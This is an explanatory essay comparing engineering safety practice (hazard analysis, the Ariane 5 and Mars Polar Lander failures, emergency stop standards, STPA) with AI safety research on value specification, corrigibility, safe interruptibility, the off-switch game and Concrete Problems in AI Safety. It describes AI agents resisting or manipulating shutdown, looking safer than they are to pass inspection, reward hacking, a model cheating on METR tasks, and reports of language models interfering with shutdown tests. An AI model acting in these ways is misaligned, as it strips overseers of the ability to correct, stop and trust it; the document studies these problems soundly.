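Muehlhauser asked Vassev to consider a requirement of that kind, the rule that a self-driving car must never be in a state in which it has injured a pedestrian. He presumed that nobody could yet write a formal version of this rule, and asked what an engineer could write instead that would make people more confident in the car.

Vassev began by saying that 100% safety is not possible. He proposed listing the critical situations that bring the car near pedestrians, describing each one formally, and specifying a behaviour for the car in each. Near a school, the car slows to 20 mph. If its brakes fail close to pedestrians, it turns off the engine. In snow or poor visibility, it slows down and turns on its lights. The list comes from a conventional hazard analysis, much like the procedure in ISO/IEC's Guide 51.

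A proof that the car obeys every rule on the list would not show that the car is safe. A car at 20 mph can still kill a child, and a car without brakes keeps rolling after its engine stops. Pedestrians may also be hurt in a situation that nobody thought to include. Vassev guessed that formal methods might support "up to 99%" safety, but stressed that this was intuition. If he meant one failure in every 100 occasions when the protection has to act, that is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, whereas SIL 4 allows at most one in 10,000.

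Vassev said that engineers can formalise nearly anything they can measure or describe as a function, but not human behaviour, ethics or feelings, because nobody knows how to express an emotional bias as a meaningful system state.

### How requirements go wrong

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics and a founder of software safety, maintains that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. The program follows its specification, but the specification is wrong, incomplete or based on false assumptions about the program's surroundings. The evidence from accidents is limited. When Leveson studied spacecraft losses, she found that several reports attributed the loss to software without any investigation of how it had been developed.

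Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), had better data. In 1993 she analysed the errors engineers found while testing the software of two unmanned spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog summary with the same title as her paper, 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors were safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each one she traced the fault in the program, the human mistake that caused it, and the weakness in the process that let the mistake through.

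The largest group, software that performed a required function incorrectly, made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, or about 45 and 57 errors. Faults in a condition or limit, such as a wrong threshold, were less common but especially likely to be safety-related (73%). Lutz found that developers had usually failed to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases the requirement was missing. Most errors at the interfaces between components came from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. Errors unrelated to safety more commonly came from the design stage.

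Her study covered only two spacecraft, and the engineers caught these errors before launch, so it is not a study of accidents. Still, it agrees with HSE's finding that specification was the largest source of the control-system failures HSE examined. Lutz recommended writing "defensive" requirements, which state what the software should do with impossible inputs, overloads and other unexpected conditions.

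The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, showed what can happen without correct requirements. Easterbrook (2005), in lecture slides on the failure, traces it to software copied from Ariane 4. The guidance units needed this software only before launch, but it stayed on for about 40 seconds afterwards in case of a late hold in the countdown. An analysis for Ariane 4 had concluded that a certain number could never grow too large for its storage space, so the programmers left out the code to handle an overflow, which also saved processor time. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed faster, and the number overflowed. The designers had assumed that any fault would be a random hardware failure, so the active guidance unit shut down in favour of its backup, which ran identical software and had already failed in the same way. About 31 seconds after launch, the main computer read a diagnostic message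 as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limit, and the rocket began to break up two seconds later.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. It sent no data on the way down, so the review board at JPL could give only a most probable cause, which it reconstructed as follows:

1. About 1,500 metres above the ground, the lander unfolded its three legs, each of which had a sensor for detecting the surface.
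2. The jolt of unfolding made at least one sensor give a brief false signal of touchdown.
3. The software recorded the touchdown and never cleared the record.
4. At about 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown records. It found one and shut down the descent engines.
5. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. The planned speed was 2.4.

Engineers knew the legs could produce false signals. The spacecraft requirements restricted the use of the sensor data until shortly before landing, but the software requirements did not mention false signals at leg deployment, so a programmer who followed them had no reason to discard an early reading.

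Better planning reduces such mistakes but probably can't eliminate them. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observed that engineers on complex projects keep discovering requirements after a system is in use. That is tolerable when they can send a software update, but no update could help the lander after it crashed.

### The cauldron and the Moon

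MIRI (2014) drew a distinction these engineers would have recognised, between verification research, which looks for tools to confirm that complex systems match their specifications, and requirements research, which asks what people would want from a general AI and what kind of system could provide it. MIRI chose to work mainly on requirements, partly because few others did. It accepted that a proof about an AI system gives strong probabilistic evidence, not certainty, because the assumptions behind the proof are uncertain. That is a more modest hope than the provable safety in Yampolskiy and Fox.

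It gave two reasons why general AI would be harder to specify than a spacecraft. One was that general AI has no fixed use, which also makes Guide 51 hard to apply to general-purpose models. The other was that a system that models its programmers might choose actions that make it look safer than it is, if passing inspection serves its goal.

Researchers call the difficulty of stating what humans want precisely enough for a powerful optimiser the value specification problem. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, explained it in a 2017 talk at Google with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, imagined the broom running a program that gives a score to each outcome, searches through the available actions and takes one with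 a high expected score. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The expected score of an action is then the probability that the cauldron will be full:

expected score = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

The broom has a reason to keep pouring even though its goal looks modest, with a score that can never exceed 1. It can't be certain that the cauldron is full, because the cauldron might leak or the water might be slightly below the brim. Another bucket makes success slightly more likely, and spilling water on the floor doesn't lower the score. The last column of the table adds a penalty of 0.01 for each bucket spilled. The figures are invented.

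| The broom's choice | P(full) | Score as written | Score with the floor included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the cauldron looks full | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |
| Pour 1 more bucket | 0.9991 | 0.9991 | 0.9891 |
| Pour 100 more buckets | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | −0.0001 |

With the score as written, the broom pours 100 more buckets. Adding the penalty makes it stop, but this solves only the problem Mickey has already noticed. If the broom draws the water from a neighbour's well, the score needs another term, and so on for everything else he cares about. Soares concluded that people would have to build systems that learn human values, since nobody could write all of them down.

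Researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies the wording of its objective in a way its designers did not intend. The system does not need to be intelligent to do this. Soares cites a case in which Bird and Layzell reported that a simple program imitated natural selection to evolve a circuit that produces a steady oscillation. Bird and Layzell expected the circuit to use the capacitor on the chip, but it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio, picked up the oscillation of a nearby test device and replayed it.

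In MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), Soares distinguishes alignment theory from ordinary safety work by imagining a Moon landing in a world that has rockets but no calculus. Safety engineers make sure that the rocket survives the launch and that the crew can escape, and they aim for an acceptable level of safety. Target selection means choosing where to land, which for AI means deciding what to use a powerful system for. Alignment theory studies how to direct such a system at any chosen target, and Soares compares its state at the time to asking how to fire a cannonball into orbit around a perfectly round planet with no air. His first, deliberately pointless benchmark for it was whether anyone with unlimited computing power could program a machine that reliably makes as much diamond as possible.

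He used "safety engineering" in the engineers' sense, and noted that Yampolskiy used the term differently, to include some of what MIRI called alignment. Under this division, a machine aimed perfectly at a terrible target would count as aligned with it, though he did not say so. Critics have since charged that alignment confuses safety with carrying out somebody's intentions.

### One problem or two

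Russell, Dewey and Tegmark connected the engineers' problem with MIRI's in their 2015 research priorities. The 2016 copy, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, separates verification from validity, which engineers call validation, and sums up validity in the question "Did I build the right system?" The Mars lander and the broom were both failures of validity, and a perfect proof that the program met its specification would not have helped in either case.

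The two problems share more than vocabulary. In both, the person writing the specification fails to think of something that they recognize as soon as somebody points it out. Mickey knows that he wants a dry floor, and the lander's engineers knew that the legs could jolt the sensors. The difficulty is writing all such knowledge down before it is needed.

But a safety requirement usually names states to avoid in a bounded use. The blade's designer can ignore almost everything else in the world, because a stopped blade harms nobody. The broom's objective ranks every outcome the broom can bring about, and it gives no weight to anything its writer left out. Soares concludes from this, as an engineer would, that developers should begin with goals of limited scope before they try to solve "all of morality", and he says that precision is a virtue in safety-critical software. A developer who follows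 that advice has a problem much closer to the engineers' than to the one MIRI feared, though it gets harder again as customers ask for systems that can do anything.

An ordinary controller also does not search for gaps in its specification. The lander's software was not seeking an early shutdown and met the flaw because of the way the legs unfolded. If a specification goes wrong in one situation out of a million, a controller that meets situations at random will usually work for a long time before it fails. But a program that compares a million possible plans and picks the highest-scoring one will choose the flawed plan the first time, if the flaw makes that plan score highest. A low failure rate in random situations therefore gives little assurance about an optimiser. Soares compares this to computer security, where an attacker may combine a dozen individually harmless weaknesses to break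 in.

This difference is one of degree, because Bird and Layzell's program already searched well enough to surprise them. Engineers who use software to optimise a design face a mild version of MIRI's problem today, and can often deal with it by using tools the optimiser doesn't control to check the result.

Training a system instead of programming it adds another problem. The lander's code met its software requirements, but a trained system may not even adopt the goal its developers wrote. Soares's example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that want love, good food and birth control. He expected the same of AI trained as a black box, which might do what its developers want in training and something else in new conditions. Developers could not detect this by inspecting the written objective, however carefully they had validated it.

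As Soares says, the engineers closest to MIRI's situation are those who build space probes. They get one attempt, and can repair a fault from Earth only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that installs updates all still work. He describes how NASA has three teams write the same software separately and settles disagreements between the versions by vote. This protects against a bug in one team's code but not against a mistake in the specification that all three share.

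Some recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures to more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR does not regard the figures as robust. The wide range reflects the difference between passing a task's written test and doing the task as intended. METR could calculate it only because its staff recognised the cheating. In 2014 MIRI feared that a system would pass a safety inspection in the same way without anyone noticing, and these figures are no evidence for or against that.

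## The emergency stop button and the AI off switch

People need to be able to stop a machine that meets its specification but still does something dangerous. Factory machines usually have a red emergency stop button for this, and a common answer to worries about powerful AI is that people can always pull the plug. The rules for emergency stop buttons are written for machines that do nothing to keep people from pressing them. Between 2014 and 2017, a few AI theorists worked out what might happen if a machine could interfere.

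### How an emergency stop works

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the rules for the button. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. It must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, a rule already in ISO (1996). The one exception is that it must not override other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. The machine stays stopped until somebody resets the button by hand, and the reset must not restart it. ISO also calls for a design that lets people press the button without first thinking through the consequences.

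The emergency stop button is a last resort. ISO calls it a complementary measure and forbids designers from using it in place of guards, because it helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), covers the electrical equipment of machines and sorts stops into three categories. The descriptions below follow the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, and the last column is from *Stop Category* by the sensor maker wenglor.

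| Category | How the machine stops | Allowed in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once. A robot arm may leave its programmed path as each joint brakes as hard as it can | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, and power goes off once it stands still | Yes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control, and power stays on | No |

Category 0 is the simplest because it requires no calculation. Category 1 is better when losing power is dangerous, as with a heavy saw blade that would spin for another minute without a powered brake. ISO requires that the stop create no new hazards and notes that some equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck that holds a workpiece in place.

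Engineers usually make the emergency stop independent of the program that runs the machine. In the simplest design, pressing the button opens a contact and cuts the supply to the motor. A bug in the control program can't prevent the stop, because the program plays no part in it. IEC describes a broader version of this idea in its functional safety standard, where safety in most situations comes from several systems that use different technologies.

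The stop also has to bring the machine to a safe state. Schneider Electric quotes a process industry definition of this, "State of the process when safety is achieved", so the engineer still has to work out what that state is. A blade is safe when it has stopped. A chemical reactor may need its heating off but its cooling pumps running. An aircraft in flight can't reach a safe state by switching off, because it has to fly to the ground first, so its designers concentrate on keeping it flying after a fault. ISO excludes machines from its standard if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

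### Why a machine might resist

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that, like the broom, picks whichever action gives the highest expected score. Such an agent will usually score less if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. It also has a reason to protect its goal. Suppose it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, which is likely enough given how hard human values are to specify. It would still use its current goal to decide whether to change, and changing would score badly by that goal.

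They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds other systems only if people can correct those too. They accept that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button, but it becomes difficult when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking people out of pressing the button, or building a second system without a button.

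Penalising deception does not solve this, in their view, because the agent would look for a way round the penalty, as it would with any added rule. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it burning bread.

### The price of a shutdown

The obvious design gives the agent its normal goal until somebody presses the button, then rewards it for shutting down. The size of that reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The agent can block the button and lose 1 point, or get somebody to press it without losing any.

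| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Get it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **9** | 4 |
| 9 | **9.5** | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | **16** |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 8 and 10. If the penalty for blocking the button were 0.1 instead of 1, the reward would have to be between 9.8 and 10, so designers have almost no margin for error when an agent can interfere easily. Setting the reward too high may be worse than setting it too low, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to frighten programmers into pressing it.

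This complicates the proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) to give an AI system the goal of being shut down. Shutdown is easier to define than most goals, and a system that escaped human control and reached its off-button would press it and shut down. The proposal works best if the system can always reach the button itself. Soares and colleagues' warning applies when it can't.

Soares and colleagues also examined a more careful method, called utility indifference, that Armstrong had developed. It adjusts the reward as the agent's prospects change, so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as the agent expects from carrying on:

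adjustment = expected score if nobody presses − expected shutdown reward if somebody does

If the agent expects 10 points from carrying on and 3 from shutting down, it gets 7 extra points when somebody presses the button, so it expects 10 either way. It then won't give up even a fraction of a point to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down when told to.

An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey the button takes a little extra effort, which the agent will not make, because the adjustment that makes it indifferent also makes up for whatever it loses when the machinery fails to stop. Soares later explained that such a system behaves as though the button will never be pressed. It would not tamper with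 the button, but it would consider the button's code useless and approve an update that deleted it.

The second failure is that the agent may manipulate whether it gets shut down. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button then stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the adjustment gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore expects 10 instead of 5, so it builds the arm. In a more serious setting, it might arrange its own shutdown whenever it has bad luck, or try to change people who would shut it down after good luck.

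None of their designs met all their requirements. They also faced the engineers' problem of determining a safe state. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, halting every crane at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the building would require parts of the agent to keep running for days. Designers of emergency stops settle such questions in advance for one machine, but nobody can do that for an agent whose activities they don't know.

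### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid its off switch by trial and error, without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors, because its owners would rather it fetched boxes. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets nothing. The average reward for a trip outside is now 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, though its owners never intended to teach it that.

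Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, imposed by the operator, and to use a learning method that such changes don't bias. Q-learning, a standard method, already meets this requirement because it judges an action by assuming that the robot will do the best thing next, whatever it actually does. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next, which may be one the operator imposed, so the robot learns to avoid situations where people step in. A simple modification to Sarsa corrects this.

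The robot must keep exploring, which constant interruptions could prevent, so the proof requires that a press sometimes has no effect early in training. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, with its adjustable constant at the maximum of 1, the button works at least 90% of the time once the robot has been in a situation 100 times, and 99% after 10,000. A smaller constant makes failed presses rarer, but ISO requires an emergency stop to work at all times. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers specified the right reward, so their result addresses bias from interruptions but does not help with a wrong goal.

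### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, who had linked the engineers' idea of validation to AI in 2015, summed up the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". With three colleagues at Berkeley he looked for an agent that would want to keep its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has a plan, and three choices:

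- It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it shows the human the plan and lets her allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains from the off switch because it learns from the human's decision whether the plan is good. A switch triggered at random would give it no such information and would be worth nothing to it.

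The human now errs with probability e, either stopping a good plan or allowing a bad one. The second column shows a more confident robot, which assigns its plan a 0.9 probability of being good.

| Robot's choice | Plan good with probability 0.6 | Plan good with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer, human never errs | 6 | 9 |
| Defer, human errs with probability e | 6 − 14e | 9 − 11e |

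The confident robot stops deferring and acts at once when 9 − 11e falls below 7, which means e exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18. The doubtful robot keeps deferring until e reaches about 0.43, and then it switches itself off instead of acting. A robot that was certain its plan was good would defer only to a human who never errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) then covered every belief the robot might hold and every pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

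A robot is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red button. But a refusal is only as reliable as the robot's estimates. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in the robot's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey. In the example above, if a programmer left out the chance of a −20 outcome, the robot would be certain but wrong, and would treat a press of the switch as the human's mistake. The off switch would then fail in the very case people want it for. Soares and colleagues made a similar objection in 2015. An agent might be unsure which drugs give people the most satisfaction but certain that satisfaction is the goal, and so resist anyone who tried to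 stop it drugging them.

Making the robot less confident helps only up to a point, because a robot that doubts everything cannot pick out useful plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that this problem gets worse as the number of possible plans grows. Their model lets the robot learn about the human's wishes only from her decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn her wishes from that source, and then decide for itself.

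### Does the machine have to agree?

An engineer can reply that none of this matters, because an emergency stop cuts the motor's power whatever the machine's software computes. A robot that first checks whether the person at the button is competent does not have an emergency stop. This reply is right for a great many AI systems. A robot arm that runs the most capable model in the world still stops when somebody cuts the power to its joints.

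The reply fails when the system can influence the person. An independent circuit protects the connection between the button and the motor, but not the decision to press. Somebody standing next to a blade can see a hand getting too close, whereas the supervisor of an AI system may know only what the system reports. The reply also fails if the system copies itself to other computers, since the button would be connected to only one copy. Work the system has already done can cause trouble too, as with the building machinery whose software ignores the stop. And if a hospital or a power grid comes to depend on the system, the operator, like a pilot, has no safe state to switch to and has to weigh the consequences before pressing, which ISO's rule is meant to prevent.

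Engineers can prevent some of this by keeping the system off the network, putting its stop circuit out of its reach and having a manual alternative ready. But these measures become harder to keep up just as the system becomes useful. Soares advises against running code that would try to resist a shutdown, even if you are convinced the attempt would fail. This is close to engineering practice, because Guide 51 also puts removing a hazard ahead of guarding against it, and an incentive to resist is a hazard in the design.

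The theorists' arguments concern idealised agents with explicit goals. More recently, in 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that in tests some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Critics disputed whether this showed a motive to keep running or only confusion about conflicting instructions.

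## The word "accident" in Concrete Problems in AI Safety and in system safety

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for problems that researchers could study on the machine learning systems of the day. They set superintelligence aside because they thought arguments about extreme scenarios tended to be speculative and imprecise. They called their subject "accidents", meaning unintended harm that results from designing an AI system badly.

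The school of system safety that Nancy Leveson founded already used "accident" to mean a loss that the people concerned find unacceptable, whatever its cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the word for harmful results that a system's designer did not intend. Much of the later argument comes from this difference.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office with ordinary tools. They sort the problems by where the design went wrong. In the first two rows below, the designer gave the robot the wrong objective. In the third, the designer knows the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. In the last two, the objective is right, but the way the robot learns causes the problem. The right-hand columns give the nearest older engineering idea for each problem.

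| Problem | The robot's accident | Nearest engineering idea | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Listing a machine's hazards | Researchers want one rule that covers hazards nobody listed |
| Reward hacking | It covers its camera, so it sees no mess | A worker who tapes down the switch on a guard | The machine itself defeats the check |
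| Scalable oversight | It throws away a phone as if it were a sweet wrapper | Inspecting a sample of products | The robot learns from the inspections and may learn to satisfy them |
| Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop in an electrical socket | Testing a prototype | The machine chooses the tests |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaners in an office | Use outside the stated conditions | Nobody wrote the conditions down, and the robot may not notice that it has left them |

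An engineer who worries that the robot will break the vase adds that to the list of hazards. Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty for disturbing things instead, and they explain why the simple versions fail. If the robot loses points for every difference between the office now and the office when it started, it will try to stop people from moving the chairs. A better version compares the office with what it would have looked like if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box. The designer of an emergency stop has the same problem in finding a safe state.

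"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising the robot's influence, measured by empowerment, a quantity from information theory. In the simplest case, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the robot can choose between. A robot that can put a mug on any of eight shelves has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A robot that can choose whether to press a button cutting the power to a million homes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The penalty would therefore be larger for the robot with the mug, even though the button could do far more harm. The penalty could even reward the robot for smashing the vase, because that removes the option of smashing it later.

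Reward hacking often starts when a designer rewards a measure that had tracked the real goal, and the measure then stops tracking it. A robot's use of bleach might track how much it cleans, but if the designer rewards it for using bleach, it can pour the bottle down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suggest leaving a few tempting loopholes as trip wires that set off an alarm when the robot uses them. They add that a capable enough system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while exploiting other loopholes.

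For oversight, Concrete Problems in AI Safety proposes letting the cleaning robot see its true reward only occasionally, for example on 10% of its jobs. The robot would have to learn which easily observed signals predict that reward, such as a person's answer when it asks whether the room is clean. Sweeping dirt under a rug would then be a bad strategy, because it breaks the link between those signals and the true reward. This works only if the occasional inspections include looking under the rug.

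Distributional shift has the closest engineering equivalent. Makers of automated vehicles state an operational design domain, the conditions under which a vehicle should operate, such as dry motorways by day. Most machine learning systems depend on a similar but unstated condition, that new data must follow the same pattern as the training data. Amodei and colleagues call this an implicit contract, and say it is difficult to check and rarely holds in practice. Some of them had found that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident.

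Suppose the robot makes a harmful mistake in 1% of carpeted rooms and 30% of tiled rooms, and 5% of the rooms in its training buildings were tiled. Its average error in training is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. In an office where half the rooms are tiled, it is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%. A designer who knows the office's floor plan can predict this from the training data by giving each tiled room a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 and each carpeted room a weight of about half. This method assumes that a tiled room in the office calls for the same behavior as one in training, which the designer can't test in advance. It also requires some tiled rooms in the training data. If the office has a dog and no training building did, the designer can't calculate a weight for rooms with dogs, because that would mean dividing by zero.

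Amodei and colleagues knew about engineers' work on safety. They note that specialists in systems that interact with the physical world have formally verified the US federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. They describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and less concerned with existing systems. They also accept that programmers can hard-code an override, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This is a form of functional safety, although they don't call it that. They think such overrides will not be enough when a system runs something like a power grid, because nobody can list every failure beforehand.

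### Safety as ignorance reduced

Five months earlier, Varshney (2016), an IBM researcher, had started from the engineering side in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defining safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost passes some threshold, so a badly chosen news headline isn't a safety matter. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty here is epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge that could in principle be removed, for instance about whether the training data resemble the cases the system will meet. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety only in terms of risk and the level of it that society tolerates, whereas Varshney leaves out tolerance and adds uncertainty.

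This matters because machine learning normally minimises average error on the training data. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot can choose between controller A, described above, and controller B, which makes mistakes in 4% of carpeted rooms and 5% of tiled ones.

| | Training buildings (5% tiled) | Office (50% tiled) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 2.45% | 15.5% |
| Controller B | 4.05% | 4.5% |

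Ordinary training selects A. Varshney borrows the idea of a safety margin from structural engineering, where a beam must hold more than its planned load. For each situation that might arise, the designer calculates how much worse each controller is than the best available one, then picks the controller whose largest gap is smallest. A's largest gap is 15.5 − 4.5 = 11 percentage points and B's is 4.05 − 2.45 = 1.6, so the designer picks B, accepting more errors in the familiar buildings in exchange for protection in the others.

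Safety margins are one of four engineering strategies that Varshney applies to machine learning. Another, inherently safe design, removes the hazard, as when an airship flies without hydrogen. For machine learning he suggests using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome, since a model can pick up accidental patterns from them. A third, "safe fail", keeps a system harmless when it breaks, as a fuse does. Similarly, a model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Models usually do this when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers, but Varshney warns that a very unusual case may lie far from the boundary only because the model saw nothing like it. He would send every such case to a person. For procedural safeguards, which in engineering include training and audits, he recommends better-designed software and open code and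 data.

He applies this only to what he calls Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, loans and prison sentences, where errors hurt people and data are scarce. In Type B applications, such as choosing how much to compress a video stream, minimising the average error is enough. The split makes sense when the application is known, but a general-purpose language model may recommend a film and then a drug dose in the same conversation.

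### Accidents in which nothing broke

Most older methods of hazard analysis treat an accident as a chain of events. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a pressure tank in which moisture corrodes the metal, the weakened metal bursts under pressure, and fragments hit somebody. Engineers can break the chain at any link, for example with a lining against moisture or a screen against fragments. They can also multiply the probabilities of the links to get the probability of the whole chain.

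Leveson and Thomas argue that this works for electromechanical equipment but breaks down for systems full of software and people. In one of their examples, a US Navy pilot followed instructions to aim a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead as a test. The software could substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna blocked the dummy, so the software fired a live one. In another, a car hire firm in Washington State fitted its cars with a theft alarm that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. This happened when the cars travelled by ferry, and the ferries couldn't unload until tow trucks arrived. In both cases, every part did what its designers had specified, so a search for broken parts would have found none.

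Leveson's alternative is a theory of accident causes called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety emerges from the way components interact, and accidents happen when the necessary limits on those interactions aren't enforced. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic control. Even if each airline planned sensible routes by itself, their aircraft could all arrive over Chicago at 5 pm, so somebody has to keep them apart. The controls in STAMP include regulations, insurance, company culture and the law, as well as valves and brakes.

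### The cleaning robot in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the analysis method based on STAMP. Applying its four steps to the cleaning robot shows how it differs from a list of technical problems.

**1. Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system say what they can't accept losing. For the robot, the losses might be an injury (L-1), damage to the office or to belongings (L-2), and an office that stays dirty (L-3). The analyst then names the hazards, which STPA defines as states of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings:

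- H-1: The cleaning system leaves liquid where it can injure someone or damage equipment (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: The cleaning robot is too close to a person or a fragile object to stop in time (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: The cleaning system puts something a person wants in the rubbish (L-2).
- H-4: The cleaning system reports a dirty floor as clean (L-3).

The list of hazards can't include "the robot is mopping", because the robot has to mop. It also can't include "the camera fails", because that is a cause, and naming causes this early tends to hide others. Each hazard can then be restated as a constraint, such as that liquid must stay away from live equipment.

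**2. The control structure.** The analyst draws everyone and everything that gives commands, with the feedback each receives. The developer sends the robot software updates and gets back its logs. The building manager starts and stops the robot and reads a nightly report. The robot's software controls the mop and wheels and receives camera images. Each controller acts on a process model, its understanding of what is going on, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

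**3. Unsafe control actions.** Leveson's slides, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, list four ways a command can be hazardous, and the analyst checks every command for each of them. The command here is "mop", and each example leads to H-1.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | The robot leaves a spill in a corridor |
| It gives an unsafe command | The robot mops around an open floor socket |
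| It gives a command too early or too late | The robot mops while staff are still walking through |
| It stops too soon or carries on too long | The robot leaves before it has dried the floor |

**4. Loss scenarios.** The analyst asks how each unsafe action could come about. The robot might mop around an open socket for any of these reasons:

- It never met an open socket in training and takes the floor for a flat one.
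- Its reward counts square metres cleaned and ignores sockets.
- The manager told it to stop, but it had lost its wireless connection.
- An electrician left the socket open because nobody had told her that the robot works at night.
- The developer removed a slow check for sockets after customers complained about the robot's speed.

The first two are distributional shift and a side effect, both from *Concrete Problems*. None of its five categories would lead an analyst to the electrician, yet her case has the simplest remedy, a line on the maintenance form telling her to suspend the robot.

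Reward hacking is harder to analyze with system safety methods. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows how false feedback turns into a loss with the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose computer mistook the jolt of its unfolding legs for touchdown. A robot that covers its camera also creates false feedback, so the manager receives a report of a spotless floor. Unlike the lander, the robot benefits from the false feedback. STPA covers wrong feedback, but an analyst who thinks only of noise and faulty sensors will not record this incentive.

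Leveson and Thomas say that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario the older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. They developed the method themselves, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at their own MIT workshops.

### Real accidents and the five problems

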